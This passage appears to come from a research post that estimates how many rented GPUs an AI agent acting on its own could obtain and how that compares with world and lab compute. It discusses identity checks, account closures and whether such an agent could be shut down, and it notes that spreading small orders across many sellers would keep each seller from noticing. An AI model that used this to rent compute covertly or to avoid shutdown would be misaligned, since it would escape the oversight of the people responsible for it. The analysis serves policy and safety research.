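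Splitting Kimi K2.6 between two sellers is far less demanding because its packets are about seven kilobytes. Under a four-GPU limit, splitting it would let pairs of sellers in the loose market host 4 to 13 copies instead of none. A copy would stop if either machine failed or either seller closed the buyer's account.

### Share of the world's AI computing

In all three scenarios, the buyer would hold a tiny share of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI put the total at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on March 31, 2026. The largest estimate for the buyer, 216 H100s, is about one in 94,000 of those, and 500 H100s would be about one in 40,000.

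The world total has grown since March. Epoch AI roughly estimated that 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025, so the stock grew by about four million in the three months to March. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If additions to the stock kept that pace, the total would reach about 40 million by the end of 2026, and the buyer's share would be half what it was in March. Broadcom alone shipped about two million H100-equivalents of Google's AI chips in the third quarter, according to You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*.

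These totals are estimates, based mostly on company reports and chip sales. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, they cover dedicated AI chips from the largest designers, converted to H100 equivalents by peak 8-bit speed. They exclude gaming cards, so the buyer's share of all GPUs would be even smaller.

Peak speed also understates how well newer chips run agents. Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold over a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. A buyer with older H100s would therefore have an even smaller share of the world's capacity to run agents than of its raw computing power.

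### Whether rental can be blocked

The LessWrong participants disagreed about whether anyone could keep a determined buyer, such as an AI agent acting on its own, from getting GPUs. Some argued that this would be very hard because untracked GPUs are spread around the world, many sellers rent them out with minimal checks, and some countries would keep lax rules even if others tightened theirs. Blocking such a buyer completely would mean controlling the rental of single eight-GPU machines, an ordinary product. But these participants did not claim that the buyer could get even 5% of the world's GPUs.

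Others thought it would be hard to stop an AI agent from making money through crime but relatively easy to stop it from paying for computing. They also expected a larger operation to be easier to detect, and any such agent to stay far behind the AI labs because it would have much less computing power.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. The other 29% was nearly six million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's database of large data centers covers about 46% of AI computing capacity, so more than half may be at sites it hasn't mapped. But GPUs at those sites usually already have paying customers. The scenarios suggest that the buyer would find only tens or hundreds of H100s available.

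Keeping a small buyer from renting even one node would still be difficult, because nearly every seller would have to cooperate. If a new law made 20 of the 27 sellers in the loose market verify every customer, the other seven could still supply 28 to 56 H100s, enough for up to seven copies of Kimi K2.6. In a shortage, those seven might have none free, or three of them might supply a total of 24. Identity checks would greatly reduce the buyer's total with or without a shortage.

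An individual seller can easily block an anonymous buyer at the payment step, because the seller controls the machine and can refuse the customer or close the account. But getting every seller to refuse unverified customers is a political problem, and the United States has not finalized even the more limited rule it proposed in 2024.

A buyer is harder to notice if they spread their orders across sellers. Someone who rented all 80 H100s on Vast.ai would take the site's whole supply of that model and spend $244,000 a month, which the company would almost certainly notice. If the buyer rented one node from each of 27 sellers, each seller would see only a customer spending about $15,000 a month. That is normal for a startup, so the sellers could see how much the buyer had rented in total only if they shared information.

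More accounts give sellers more chances to notice something wrong. If each account had a 2% chance of closure in a given month, independently of the others, a buyer with 27 accounts would have a 42% chance of losing at least one. Each closure would take away only eight GPUs. The buyer would lose much more if an investigator could connect the accounts, for example through payments or shared software.

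The strongest argument is that such a buyer would stay far behind the labs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 SpaceXAI, the smallest of five leading developers, used 615,000 H100-equivalents and OpenAI used 1.74 million, about 2,800 and 8,000 times the largest estimate for the buyer. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 3,300 times the buyer's spending rate of $1 million a month.

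Growth over several months would not close the gap. If sellers in the loose market doubled a paying customer's limit every month, the buyer could go from 216 H100s to 432 after one month and reach the budget limit of 527 in the next. If the buyer then earned enough extra income to expand by 20% a month, they would have about 4,700 H100s after another year, at a cost of $8.9 million a month. That is almost all of the 5,000 GPUs that would be free at 95% use in the earlier hypothetical pool of 100,000 on-demand GPUs. Prices would probably rise long before the buyer reached that size, as they did when miners rented cards in large numbers.

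The labs are growing too. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in each of 2024 and 2025, or about 12% a month. If that continued, a buyer who started with 527 H100s and grew by 20% a month would need about 12 years to catch up with OpenAI. A buyer who doubled every month could in theory catch up in less than a year and a half, but would then need more than 40 million H100s, twice the world total of March 2026.

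But a buyer could cause harm with fewer GPUs than a lab has. People who doubted that rental could be blocked mainly argued that such an agent would be hard to shut down, and a few nodes might be enough to keep it running. A few hundred agents could also do a lot of fraud or hacking, depending on the model's abilities.

The size of the gap would matter less if governments made the labs slow down. One participant in the discussion argued that a world able to coordinate a big slowdown could also severely restrict AI agents operating on their own. Another agreed that this would reduce the risk, but guessed that powerful agents might still make a serious slowdown 20% less likely to work, and thought that cutting them off completely might be considerably harder than slowing the labs. The number of companies involved supports that view, since a handful of labs use a large share of the world's AI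 computing, while dozens or hundreds of companies rent out GPUs.

A slowdown could also make GPUs easier to rent. If labs needed fewer machines, some of their capacity would probably return to the rental market, as happened when Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. That is more than 200 times the largest estimate of what the buyer could hold. Most of the returned GPUs would probably go to customers with contracts, but with GPUs less scarce than in early 2026, limiting the buyer would depend more on account limits and identity checks.
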